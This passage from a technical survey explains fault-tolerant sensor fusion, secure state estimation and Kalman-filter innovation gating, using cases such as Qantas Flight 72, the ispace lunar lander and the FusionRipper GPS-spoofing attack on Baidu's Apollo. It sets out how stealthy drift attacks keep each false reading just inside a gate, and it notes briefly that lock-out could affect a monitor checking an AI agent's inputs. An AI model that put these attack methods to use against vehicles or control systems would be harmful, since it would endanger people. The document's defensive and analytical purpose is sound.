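4. Take the midpoint of each remaining region and average the midpoints in proportion to the weights. This gives the point estimate. The interval estimate runs from the lowest remaining point to the highest, and is the same as Marzullo's.

In the previous section's example, the correct intervals are A = [9, 12], B = [10, 13] and C = [11, 14], and D is faulty. D sends [15, 18] to one node and [12.5, 15.5] to another. For the first node, only [11, 12] lies in three intervals, so the output is its midpoint, 11.5. For the second node, [12.5, 13] also lies in three intervals, B, C and D. Both regions have weight 3, so the output is the average of their midpoints, 11.5 and 12.75, which is 12.125.

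| D, as a node receives it | Regions in at least three intervals | Point estimate | Interval estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| [15, 18] | [11, 12] | 11.5 | [11, 12] |
| [12.5, 15.5] | [11, 12] and [12.5, 13] | 12.125 | [11, 13] |
| [13, 16] | [11, 12] and the point 13 | 12.25 | [11, 13] |
| [7, 10] | the point 10 and [11, 12] | 10.75 | [10, 12] |

A region's weight does not depend on its width, so the region from 12.5 to 13 counts as much as one twice as wide, and so does the single point 13. This makes the output sensitive to small shifts in the sensors' intervals. If D shifts from [13, 16] to [13.01, 16.01], the point estimate drops from 12.25 to 11.5, a larger change than in the midpoint of Marzullo's interval.

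### Precision is not accuracy

The two nodes' outputs differ by 0.625, which measures precision. If the true temperature is 11.2, the first node is off by 0.3 and the second by 0.925, and these errors measure accuracy.

Ao and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart the honest nodes' outputs can be. A region survives only if at least n − f intervals cover it. At most f of those are faulty, so at least n − 2f honest intervals must cover it. In the example, every output must therefore lie where at least two of A, B and C overlap, which is from 10 to 13. For Marzullo's algorithm, the precision bound is the width of that range, here 3. For the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, it is the same width divided by 1 + α, where

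α = (n − f) / ((2n − f)·f).

With n = 4 and f = 1, α is 3/7, so the bound is 0.7 times the width, or 2.1. In the example, D causes the largest disagreement by sending [13, 16] to one node and [7, 10] to another, which puts the two nodes' point estimates 1.5 apart.

Despite the better bound, the Brooks-Iyengar outputs are not always closer together. Ao and colleagues measure disagreement under Marzullo's algorithm from the end of one node's interval to the opposite end of another's, but under the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm they measure it between two points. If the nodes used the midpoints of Marzullo's intervals in the example, the worst disagreement would be 1, less than the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm's 1.5. The advantage in the bound also shrinks in large systems with many faults. With 31 nodes, ten of them faulty, the Brooks-Iyengar bound is 0.96 of Marzullo's.

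The two algorithms have the same accuracy guarantee because they produce the same interval, and additional rounds do not improve that guarantee. Ao and colleagues discuss a method by Mahaney and Schneider in which repeated rounds can make the disagreement between nodes as small as the designer likes, but the bound on the error never falls below the error of the honest readings. If every honest thermometer reads two degrees high, the nodes will converge on a temperature two degrees too high.

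Nodes that receive different readings and do not exchange them also face a trade-off between accuracy and agreement. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, prove this by scoring each fusion rule on a weighted sum of the nodes' average squared error and the average squared difference between their outputs. If only agreement counts, the best rule is for every node to ignore its sensors and output the same constant. If only accuracy counts, each node should output the expected value of the measured quantity given its own readings, which differs from node to node. For any weighting in between, a unique best rule exists, and they show how to find it by optimisation. They also prove a lower bound on the combined loss.

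Computing that rule requires the joint probability distribution of the truth and all the readings, which is rarely available. The proof of the lower bound also assumes that the faulty sensors are equally likely to be any of the sensors, and that their reports are independent of the truth and of one another. An attacker would coordinate the false reports, so the bound describes accidental faults better than attacks. The nodes can also avoid the disagreement by running the generals' procedure for every source. They would then hold identical lists and could apply the same rule to them, but this requires extra messages.

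### Weaker assumptions about honest values

These agreement bounds all assume something specific about the honest values, such as a maximum distance between them or a true value that lies in every honest interval. If even one honest node violates the assumption, the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm may no longer withstand an attack. For example, if C is honest but slightly miscalibrated and returns [12.2, 15.2] while D returns [15, 18], no point lies in three intervals, so the algorithm has no output.

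Shadmon and Arden, in *Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (2025), assume only that the true value and the honest values come from probability distributions, which may be unknown. They assume nothing about the faulty values. For every subset of a chosen size among the values a node has received, their protocol finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the values in the subset, and estimates how likely that point is to be the true value. It outputs the most likely point.

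To tolerate f faulty nodes, the subset size s must be at least 2f + 1, so that honest values are in the majority. A node waits for s + f values, and another f may never arrive, so the system needs at least s + 2f nodes, or 4f + 1. This number doesn't depend on how many quantities each node reports, whereas a standard protocol for agreeing on vectors of d numbers needs (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, which is 13 for ten numbers and one fault. In simulations with bell-shaped data and one Byzantine node, Shadmon and Arden's protocol achieved comparable accuracy with five nodes, and it was more accurate than the other protocols when the data were skewed. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, it ran 124 times as fast as the vector protocol with two faults and four numbers per node.

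The protocol also computes a region around each output from the values received, so a controller can decline to act when the region is too large. Shadmon and Arden prove that the region contains the geometric median of the honest values. That median is close to the true value only if the honest errors are centred on zero. If all the honest thermometers read two degrees high, the region will be two degrees too high. Their protocol needs weaker assumptions about honest values than the others, but the usefulness of its guarantee still depends on how honest sources err.

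### Sensors that measure different things

A vehicle's sensors do not all measure the same quantity. In the earlier example of a car on a straight road, one sensor measures position and another measures speed. The designer must therefore consider what the correct sensors can still determine if others are wrong.

Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over enough time steps determine its state uniquely. A position sensor alone makes a car observable, because two positions a second apart also give the speed. A speedometer alone does not, because it gives the same readings for cars at 100 metres and 160 metres if both move at 10 metres per second.

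Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that, without noise, the readings determine the state despite f corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2f-sparse observable. The attacker may change those sensors' readings in any way and at any time, but cannot switch to other sensors.

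The factor of two arises because two candidate states might both explain the readings, each with its own set of f corrupted sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2f sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations, so their readings must fit both states. If the system is observable from the remaining sensors alone, only one state can fit their readings, so the two candidates must be the same.

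Conversely, suppose that removing some 2f sensors makes the system unobservable. Then the remaining sensors cannot distinguish between some pair of states. If the system is in one of these states, an attacker can corrupt f of the 2f sensors so that they report what they would report in the other state. The readings would be the same if the system were in that other state and the other f of the 2f sensors were corrupted, so no method can recover the true state.

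A car with three position sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because any one position sensor is enough to locate the car after the other two are removed. Replacing one of the three with a speedometer removes this tolerance. Suppose one position sensor reports 100 and then 110 metres, the other reports 160 and then 170, and the speedometer shows 10 metres per second throughout. One of the position sensors must be corrupted, but the speedometer reading is consistent with both. The car's position is therefore unknown, even though three sensors with one fault meet the 2f + 1 threshold. Adding a third position sensor would solve the problem, but adding more speedometers would not.

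Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, explain the condition by analogy with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair damaged symbols. A code can correct f errors if any two valid messages differ in at least 2f + 1 places, and detect f errors if they differ in at least f + 1. In the car example, each sensor is a place. With three position sensors, the records for a car at 100 metres and a car at 160 metres differ in all three places, so a record with one corrupted sensor is still closer to the true record than to the other. With two position sensors and a speedometer, the records differ in only two places, which is enough to detect one corruption but not to correct it.

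A system that only has to detect an attack can therefore work with fewer sensors. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) requires the system to remain observable after the removal of f sensors, rather than 2f.

If half or more of the sensors are corrupted, no system can recover the state, because removing 2f sensors would leave none. At least 2f + 1 sensors are therefore needed here as well, and that number is enough only if each sensor can determine the whole state by itself. A designer who cannot add the right sensors can protect some of the existing ones. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes an algorithm for choosing which ones. In the car with two position sensors and a speedometer, protecting one position sensor would be enough, because the computer could rely on it alone.

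*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the condition to a safety monitor for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. When the condition isn't met, the monitor's safety guarantee fails all at once, whereas an estimate of the state would get worse gradually.

### The cost of finding the honest sensors

The condition ensures that the readings determine the state, but the computer still has to find that state without knowing which sensors are corrupted. The direct method is to try every set of f corrupted sensors and check whether the remaining readings fit a single state. There are 15,504 sets to try with 20 sensors and five corrupted, and about ten billion with 50 sensors and ten corrupted. A controller that needs a new estimate many times a second cannot test ten billion sets for each one.

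Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Some cases are easier, depending on the eigenvalues of A, the matrix that carries the state from one step to the next. These numbers describe how the system's basic patterns of motion grow or fade. If at least 2f + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue, a computer can recover the state in polynomial time. For systems in which each eigenvalue has only one independent pattern, this requirement is the same as 2f-sparse observability, so recovery is efficient whenever it is possible. The car is one of these systems, and only position sensors can observe its single eigenvalue, so the designer just has to check that it has at least 2f + 1 of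 them.

For other systems, *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) uses satisfiability modulo theories, which combines a solver for true-or-false variables with a solver for numerical constraints. Each sensor has a variable that is true if the sensor is corrupted. At most f variables can be true, and the readings of the remaining sensors must fit one common state to within the noise. The first solver selects which sensors to treat as corrupted, and the second searches for a state that fits the rest.

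When one guess about which sensors are corrupted fails, the solver can rule out many others. Suppose two of the 20 sensors measure the same position and differ by 60 metres. At least one of them must be corrupted, so the solver can reject every set of five suspected sensors that contains neither. That removes 8,568 of the 15,504 sets. In simulations, the method ran about ten times faster than the alternatives, though the worst case remains hard.

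A common shortcut is to minimise a smoother measure of the total corruption instead of the number of corrupted sensors, because standard optimisation software can do this quickly. Shoukry and colleagues show examples in which this shortcut gives wrong answers.

### What noise does to exact recovery

The theorem about exact recovery assumes that honest sensors have no noise, so any disagreement proves corruption. With noise, a small disagreement could come from either noise or corruption, and the computer can only recover the position to within a bounded error. Suppose three position sensors are each accurate to within 1 metre when honest, at most one is corrupted, and they read 100, 100.5 and 102.5. The first and third differ by more than 2 metres, so one of them is corrupted. If it is the third, the true position is between 99.5 and 101. If it is the first, the true position is 101.5. The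 computer cannot identify the corrupted sensor, but in both cases the position is between 99.5 and 101.5.

Mishra and colleagues find that, when f of the n sensors are corrupted and the noise is Gaussian, the smallest error any method can guarantee is that of a Kalman filter running on the least informative n − f sensors. An attacker can make the f most useful sensors report only zeros, and even an estimator that knew which sensors were corrupted would then have only the other n − f to work with.

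Their own method achieves this limit. A preliminary version, *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), describes it for a state that is a single number. The computer runs a separate Kalman filter on every group of n − f sensors. Over a long window, it compares each sensor's readings with its group's estimate, and accepts the group if every sensor's average squared difference is no larger than noise would produce. At least one group has no corrupted sensors, so the computer will almost certainly find a group to accept.

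An accepted group may still contain corrupted sensors, but at least one of its n − f members is honest, because n − f is greater than f. The estimate stayed close to that sensor's readings, so it must also have stayed close to the truth. A corrupted sensor can therefore pass the test only if it adds little error to the estimate. When the state has several components, one honest sensor may not be enough to determine it, but every group contains at least n − 2f honest sensors, and 2f-sparse observability ensures that these are enough.

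The guarantee applies to the average error over a long window, and it assumes that the attacker keeps to the same sensors and cannot know the noise in advance. A large error lasting only a few seconds may have little effect on the average, but it could cause a crash in a moving car.

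## Innovation gating in the Kalman filter

Voting needs several sources that report on the same thing. A car with a single satellite receiver cannot use voting, but it can test each reading against the position that the state model predicts. Innovation gating is the standard form of this check. It relies on the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a moving system and the likely size of the error in that estimate.

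### Prediction and correction

The filter stores an estimate x and its variance P, the average squared error to expect in x. If the state has several components, P is a matrix. At each step the filter first predicts:

x⁻ = A·x

P⁻ = A·P·Aᵀ + Q

A and the disturbance w come from the state model described earlier, and Q is the variance of w. The raised minus marks a value from before the new reading, and ᵀ means that the rows and columns of a matrix change places. The filter then corrects the prediction with the new reading y:

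ν = y − H·x⁻

S = H·P⁻·Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻·Hᵀ·S⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K·ν

P = (I − K·H)·P⁻

H is the matrix written as C in the state model, R is the variance of the sensor's noise, and I is the identity matrix. The innovation ν is the reading minus its predicted value, and S is the innovation's expected variance. The gain K sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to its prediction.

Suppose the state is a position in metres along a road, so that H is 1. The prediction is 100, P⁻ is 4 and R is 5. Then S is 9 and K is 4/9. A reading of 105 gives an innovation of 5 and moves the estimate to 102.2. The variance P falls from 4 to 2.2.

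The equation for P does not contain the reading, so P would also fall to 2.2 after a corrupted reading of 850, even though the estimate would jump to 433. P describes the error to expect if the model is right.

### The test on the innovation

The reading is the true position plus the sensor's noise, and the prediction is the true position plus a prediction error. Subtracting the prediction from the reading cancels the true position, so the innovation contains only the two errors. If these are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, their variances add, so the innovation's variance S is 4 + 5 = 9. Dividing the innovation by the square root of S, here 3, gives a number that follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, prove the general result for several sensors and add that successive innovations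 are independent when the model is right.

The square of that number, ν²/S, is the normalised innovation squared, or the reading's score. The chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. That variable falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of cases, so a gate with a threshold of 1.96² = 3.841 rejects 5% of uncorrupted readings. In the example, a reading of 107 has a score of 49/9 = 5.44, so the filter discards it and keeps the estimate at 100. A reading of 105 has a score of 2.78 and passes, as does any reading between 94.1 and 105.9.

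For a reading with m components, the score is νᵀ·S⁻¹·ν. This is a sum of m independent squares and follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For two components, the threshold is −2 times the natural logarithm of the false rejection rate, or 5.99 for a rate of 5%.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) points out that normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so any finite threshold will reject some fault-free readings. With one reading per second, a 5% gate discards about three fault-free readings a minute. A looser gate discards fewer but takes longer to detect a growing fault. The US Air Force Academy course notes *Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* give an exercise in which the error in a satellite distance grows by 3 metres per second and S is 25. With a threshold of 8.83, which falsely rejects 0.3%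 of readings, the gate reacts after five seconds. With a threshold of 4, it reacts after 3.3 seconds but discards about 4.6% of fault-free readings. The exercise ignores the faulty readings that pass before the gate reacts and pull the prediction towards the fault, so a real gate would be slower.

### Gating, voting and down-weighting

A gate works with a single sensor, whereas a median needs most of its sensors to be correct. But a gate also needs a sound prediction and the correct probability distribution for the errors, while a median needs no history. The gate's result depends on both the reading and the filter's predicted variance. If P⁻ were 40 instead of 4, S would be 45, and the reading of 107 would score 1.09 and pass.

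Designers with several sensors can combine the two ideas by running a bank of filters, as Mishra and colleagues do. In the version in the USAFA notes, each filter leaves out one sensor, and the filter whose innovations stay normal is the one that leaves out the faulty sensor.

A gate either uses a reading in full or ignores it. The alternative is to reduce a reading's influence gradually as it moves away from the prediction. The ordinary update chooses the x that minimises (x − 100)²/4 + (y − x)²/5, so a reading's pull on the estimate increases without limit as the reading moves away. Robust loss functions replace the second square with a function that grows more slowly. Huber's loss, a common choice, is quadratic for small distances and linear beyond them, so the pull stops growing. The table uses the usual changeover point of 1.345 standard deviations of the sensor's noise, which is about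 3 metres here.

| Reading | Score | Estimate, no protection | Estimate, 5% gate | Estimate, Huber's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2.78 | 102.2 | 102.2 | 102.2 |
| 107 | 5.44 | 103.1 | 100 | 102.4 |
| 850 | 62,500 | 433.3 | 100 | 102.4 |

If the reading of 107 is correct, Huber's loss still makes some use of it. If the sensor is stuck at 850, Huber's loss moves the estimate by 2.4 metres, and again at the next step, while the gate rejects the sensor's readings. Other loss functions flatten out at large distances and behave almost like a gate with a gradual cutoff.

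### A lie accepted and a truth rejected

A gate can accept a corrupted reading or reject a valid one. Roysdon and Farrell (2017), in *GPS-INS Outlier Detection & Elimination using a Sliding Window Filter*, note that after either error the filter tests later readings against a wrong state and variance, which can lead to more wrong decisions and eventually to divergence, where the estimate moves ever further from the truth.

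In the example, the largest innovation that passes the gate is 5.9 metres, and the filter adds 4/9 of it to the estimate, so one corrupted reading can move the estimate by at most 2.6 metres. But the next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, and the range of readings that can pass shifts with it. An attacker who can read the sensors and knows the filter can keep every score just below the threshold, as Hashemi and colleagues describe, and so push the estimate a little further each time. The worst outcome is what the USAFA notes call hazardous misleading information, in which the true error exceeds the bound that the system guarantees and no alarm has sounded.

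A reading from a working sensor can fail the test. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* gives delay as one cause, especially in systems that must process camera images to get a measurement. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and its position reading arrives 0.2 seconds late, the reading is 6 metres behind the car. With S = 9 m², its score is 6²/9 = 4.0, so a 5% gate rejects it.

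The prediction can also be wrong because the world differs from the model. On 26 April 2023, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace flew over the rim of a crater during its descent. The ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose just as sharply. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software had a filter that rejected altitudes far from its own estimate. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on. The lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It descended slowly until its fuel ran out and then fell.

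ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that ignoring the rangefinder was a deliberate guard against hardware failure, SpaceNews reported. The estimate came from an inertial unit, which senses the lander's own motion and cannot detect a change in the terrain. The company had moved the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route.

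### Lock-out

Rejecting one correct reading does little harm if later readings pass and correct the estimate. But suppose the reading of 107 was correct and the prediction was too low because the wheel sensor that supplies the car's speed reads 1 metre per second too low. After the rejection the estimate stays at 100. One second later the car is 8 metres ahead of the prediction. If Q is 0.1, P⁻ has grown from 4 to 4.1 and S to 9.1, so the next correct reading scores 64/9.1 = 7.0 and also fails. Ten seconds after the first rejection the error is 17 metres, S is 10 and the score is 28.9. The error grows linearly with time, but the width of the gate grows only with the square root of S, so the gate never accepts a correct reading again.

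This loop, called lock-out, happens when a filter is overconfident, meaning that its error covariance P is much smaller than the actual squared error. The same loop could arise in a monitor that checks what an AI agent reads against what the agent has already accepted.

Gating can make a filter overconfident, just as too small a value of Q can. Many filters adjust their noise variances while running by comparing the average score with its theoretical value. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this goes wrong if the average includes only the readings that passed the gate. The gate removes the largest innovations, so the rest have a smaller variance than S even when the model is perfect. With one component and a 5% gate, the average score of the accepted readings is about 0.76 instead of 1. A filter that shrinks S to match will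 then reject about 9% of uncorrupted readings, and about 11% if it repeats the adjustment with the readings that pass the narrower gate.

Or's correction divides the average by the factor that the gate introduces, which depends only on the threshold and the number of components. In a simulated tracking problem, the corrected filter's noise estimate stayed close to the true value, while the uncorrected filter's estimate was biased. The bias is larger in radar tracking, where several readings may pass the gate and the filter keeps only the one closest to its prediction.

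### Reopening the gate

The simplest remedy is to increase P when the filter rejects a reading. If the filter in the example added 10 instead of 0.1 to P after the first rejection, S would be 19 one second later, and the uncorrupted reading would score 3.4 and pass. The gain would be 14/19, so the filter would remove almost 6 of the 8 metres of error in one step.

Many designers go further and reset P to a large value after several rejections in a row. A reset to 100 gives an S of 105, and the gate admits anything within 20 metres of the prediction. But a run of rejections can mean either that the filter is wrong or that the sensor is broken, and the scores look the same in both cases. A filter that resets this way will therefore accept a false value if the sensor repeats it for long enough. For example, if the sensor is stuck 15 metres from the truth and the prediction was correct, the reset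 moves the estimate by more than 14 metres towards the false reading.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), therefore recommends giving operators one command that overrides the test for a chosen type of measurement and another that resets P without changing the estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup trajectory that no reading has altered since the filter started, from which the filter can restart. The backup becomes less accurate with time, but corrupted readings cannot affect it.

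Another weakness of gating is that a single reading contains little information. Testing a window of readings together helps because noise averages out while a constant error accumulates. If a fault shifts every innovation by one standard deviation, a 5% gate rejects only about one reading in six. The sum of 30 scores, however, averages 60 with the fault and 30 without it, so it will usually exceed its 5% threshold of 43.8 when the fault is present.

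Lengthening the window can make the test less reliable. Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, calculate what happens when the filter's variances are slightly wrong, as they always are in practice. With eight measurements per step and a planned false alarm rate of one in 10,000, a variance error of only 4% can raise the rate a hundredfold as the window grows. An error in the other direction makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, but the test loses much of its power to detect faults. Fault-free readings from early in a long window also dilute the effect of a fault that starts late. Quartararo and Langel therefore run several windows of different lengths at once, together with the test on the latest reading, and divide the permitted false alarms among them. In their simulations of satellite navigation with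 good inertial sensors, this combination reliably detected slow faults after the position error had reached only tens of metres.

Keeping a window of recent readings also lets a filter revise its decisions. The ordinary Kalman filter cannot recover a reading it has discarded or remove one it has absorbed. Roysdon and Farrell keep the raw readings from the last several seconds and re-estimate the whole window at each step, so a reading rejected at first can be used later if it is still in the window. On a ten-minute drive past tall buildings and trees in Riverside, California, the ordinary filter's position error was below 1 metre about 90% of the time but exceeded 3 metres at its worst. With windows longer than five seconds, the error never reached 1 metre. Some of the improvement comes from handling nonlinear equations better, so the experiment does not show how much comes from reconsidering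 rejections.

Neither the single-reading test nor the summed test is very sensitive to correlated sensor errors. Haydon and Brashar simulated pairs of innovations with a correlation of 0.5, and both tests flagged fewer than 2% of cases. A test they designed to detect correlation flagged 99%.

### Qantas Flight 72

A rule that prevents lock-out can also admit a corrupted reading, as happened on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. *In-flight upset* (2011) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) final report on the accident. The aircraft did not use a Kalman filter for the quantity involved, but its computers tested each reading against a reference and held an old value when the test failed.

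The quantity was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when they register a high value. Three sensors measured the angle, each through its own data unit. The computers used the median of the three units' values for most quantities, but not for this one, because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could be wrong together, which would make the median wrong too.

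The computers instead averaged the readings from sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, and compared each with the median. If either differed too much from the median, the computers kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor differed by that much for more than one second, they ignored its data unit for the rest of the flight.

Airbus had added the hold after a test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on the right were briefly wrong and the earlier algorithm rejected the left sensor, which was correct. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The computers therefore had to take a new value at the end of each hold before they could start another, and used that first value without comparing it with the median.

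During the flight, data unit 1 began to send short spikes, probably because it labelled the value of one quantity as another. The computers filtered out almost all of them. Two minutes later, one spike started a hold and a second was present when the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the recorded movements in a simulation with sensor 1 at 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 at 2.3, which gave the computers an average of about 26. On the aircraft, the computers commanded the nose down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured.

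Only one of the three sources was corrupted, so the median of the three angles would have stayed close to the true value throughout. Airbus had good reason not to use the median, but its replacement also assumed that no spike would be present when a hold ended. The safety assessment considered spikes and concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single unit. The only dangerous case it identified was two units failing simultaneously, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated, unflagged spikes among the ways the unit could fail.

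The ATSB found no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft. The same data unit had sent spikes for 30 minutes on a flight in 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path. That record is good evidence about accidental faults, in which the spikes are spaced by chance, but an attacker who knew the length of the hold could choose the spacing. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident. The ATSB says that limiting how fast each input could change, or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect. It advises designers to test how a system handles different inputs in each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes.

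## Slow drift that passes every test

Stealthy drift is corruption in steps small enough for every reading to pass the gate. An attacker who keeps each reading just inside the gate can push the estimate a little further each time, because each new prediction starts from the shifted estimate.

The filter from the earlier example predicts a position of 100 metres with a variance of 4, and its sensor has a noise variance of 5. Suppose the car stands still at 100 and Q is 1.78. The variance then falls to 2.2 after each reading and returns to 4 before the next, so the gain stays at 4/9. Now suppose the only position sensor always reports 5 metres more than the filter predicts.

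| Step | Reading | Score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 2.78 | 102.2 |
| 2 | 107.2 | 2.78 | 104.4 |
| 3 | 109.4 | 2.78 | 106.7 |
| 20 | 147.2 | 2.78 | 144.4 |

Every score is below 3.84, the threshold of a 5% gate, but each reading moves the estimate by 2.2 metres, so the error after twenty steps is 44 metres. The filter's variance is still 2.2, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.5 metres. A reading of 147.2 at the first step would have scored 248.

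A second, uncorrupted position sensor may not help. If it has the same accuracy but reports only after three false readings, the estimate is by then 6.7 metres too high, and the uncorrupted reading scores 4.9. The gate rejects it, and lock-out then keeps the false estimate in place.

### How fast the error can grow

Let d(t) be the amount that the corruption has added to the estimate by step t, compared with what the same filter would have produced from honest readings. Both versions of the filter predict with the same A and correct with the same K, so subtracting one from the other gives

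d(t+1) = A·d(t) + K·Δν(t+1)

where Δν is the change that the corruption makes to the innovation. A test on innovations limits Δν, but it does not limit d. The corruption in the reading itself is

a(t+1) = Δν(t+1) + H·A·d(t)

The second term is the part of the offset that is already in the shifted prediction. At step 20 of the example, the reading is 47.2 metres too high, but the prediction already includes 42.2 metres of that, so the innovation is only 5 metres. Neither equation contains a noise term, so an attacker who adds offsets to genuine readings can calculate the whole sequence of offsets in advance from A, H and K.

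The long-run behavior of d depends on A. The table varies only A, with the gain fixed at 4/9 and the innovation shift at 5.

| A | A quantity that behaves this way | d after 20 steps | Limit of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | the temperature of a heated room that cools by itself | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| 1 | the position of a parked car | 44.4 | none |
| 1.1 | the tilt of a falling pole | 127 | none |

If A is below 1, old errors fade and the drift levels off. If A is 1 or more, the drift never stops. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave the exact condition for systems with many sensors and many components of state. (Their web page for the paper warns that the published proof of one theorem is wrong, but that the theorem is correct, and links to a new proof.) Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical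 Systems*, restate the condition. An attacker can make the error grow without limit, while hardly raising the chance of an alarm, if and only if three things are true:

- The system has a pattern of motion that does not fade by itself, which means an eigenvalue of A with a magnitude of at least 1.
- The attacker controls every sensor that responds to that pattern.
- False readings can push the filter's error into that pattern.

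A car on a straight road meets the first condition, because a constant error in its position never fades. Only position sensors respond to such an error, so an attacker who controls all of them can move the estimate any distance, and an uncompromised speedometer will not reveal it. If one position sensor is uncompromised, its innovation grows with d until it triggers the alarm. One is enough because the system only has to detect the attack. Recovering the true state requires the stronger condition of 2f-sparse observability.

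The theorem assumes that a large innovation raises an alarm, whichever sensor causes it. A gate that silently discards the reading loses this protection, because it throws away the honest sensor's evidence.

Jovanov and Pajic assume a strong attacker who knows the model of the system, the filter and the detector, has the computing power to plan ahead, and can replace the compromised sensors' readings with any values, for example by intercepting messages on a vehicle's internal network. That is the right assumption for a guarantee, but it doesn't show what a weaker attacker could do to a real system.

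### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested the localisation software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which was already running a taxi service. The software combines a satellite receiver, an inertial unit, and a LiDAR locator, which matches laser scans to a stored map. A Kalman filter predicts the position from the inertial unit and corrects it with the other two, and a chi-squared test screens out outliers. The software's published position error was 5.4 centimetres, the lowest in the researchers' survey of recent work.

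The attacker in the study controls only the satellite position and tries to push the car sideways. Civilian satellite signals carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter can override them with stronger false ones. This is called spoofing. The car steers to stay in the middle of its lane, so if its estimated position falsely shifts to the right, the real car moves to the left. On a local road, moving about 90 centimetres sideways takes the car off the road, and moving 2.4 metres takes it into the oncoming lane.

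Fusion usually protects the car from such an attacker. Shen and colleagues took a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the most damaging series of false positions in each ten-second window. In 71% of the windows, even the worst attack moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. The first false reading could move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR readings arrived to correct it before the next satellite reading. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres.

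In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. Towards the end of these windows, LiDAR readings failed the chi-squared test. The estimate had moved so far that the filter treated the uncorrupted LiDAR readings as outliers and followed only the false source. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

They traced it to moments when the filter's variance was already high. The filter gives a reading more weight when its own prediction has a high variance, and less when the source does. When the LiDAR locator reports a large uncertainty, its readings correct the estimate less, and each satellite reading counts for more. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high in windows where the filter's variance was high, and about 12 times as high where the LiDAR locator reported high uncertainty. These are correlations from a single drive, but they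 agree with the filter's equations and with the harmless result on the noise-free drive. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching cause these moments, not the attacker.

FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues built, waits for such a moment and exploits it. They ran it on six recordings of real drives, one from Apollo and five from a public dataset by the Korean university KAIST. When the attack could last two minutes, it forced the estimate off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. It took about half a minute on average to succeed. On the Apollo recording, random false positions forced the estimate off the road in only 3.7% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in only 0.2%.

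The 97% and 91.3% rates are for the best settings on each recording, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When the researchers chose the settings from other drives by the same vehicle, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. They had no map for the five KAIST drives, so they assumed a LiDAR locator that always reported the true position, which makes the attack harder. They tested the attack in a simulator running the complete Apollo software, not on a real car, and the simulated car hit a road barrier in one test and a stop sign in another. Apollo was the only production system whose fusion software they could obtain, so the results do not show whether other companies' cars are vulnerable.

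Only one of the three sources was ever corrupted, so the fault bound held, but the reference failed. The car could not have identified the corrupted source by a vote, because a vote needs three sources of absolute position and the car had only two. Its inertial unit senses only motion.

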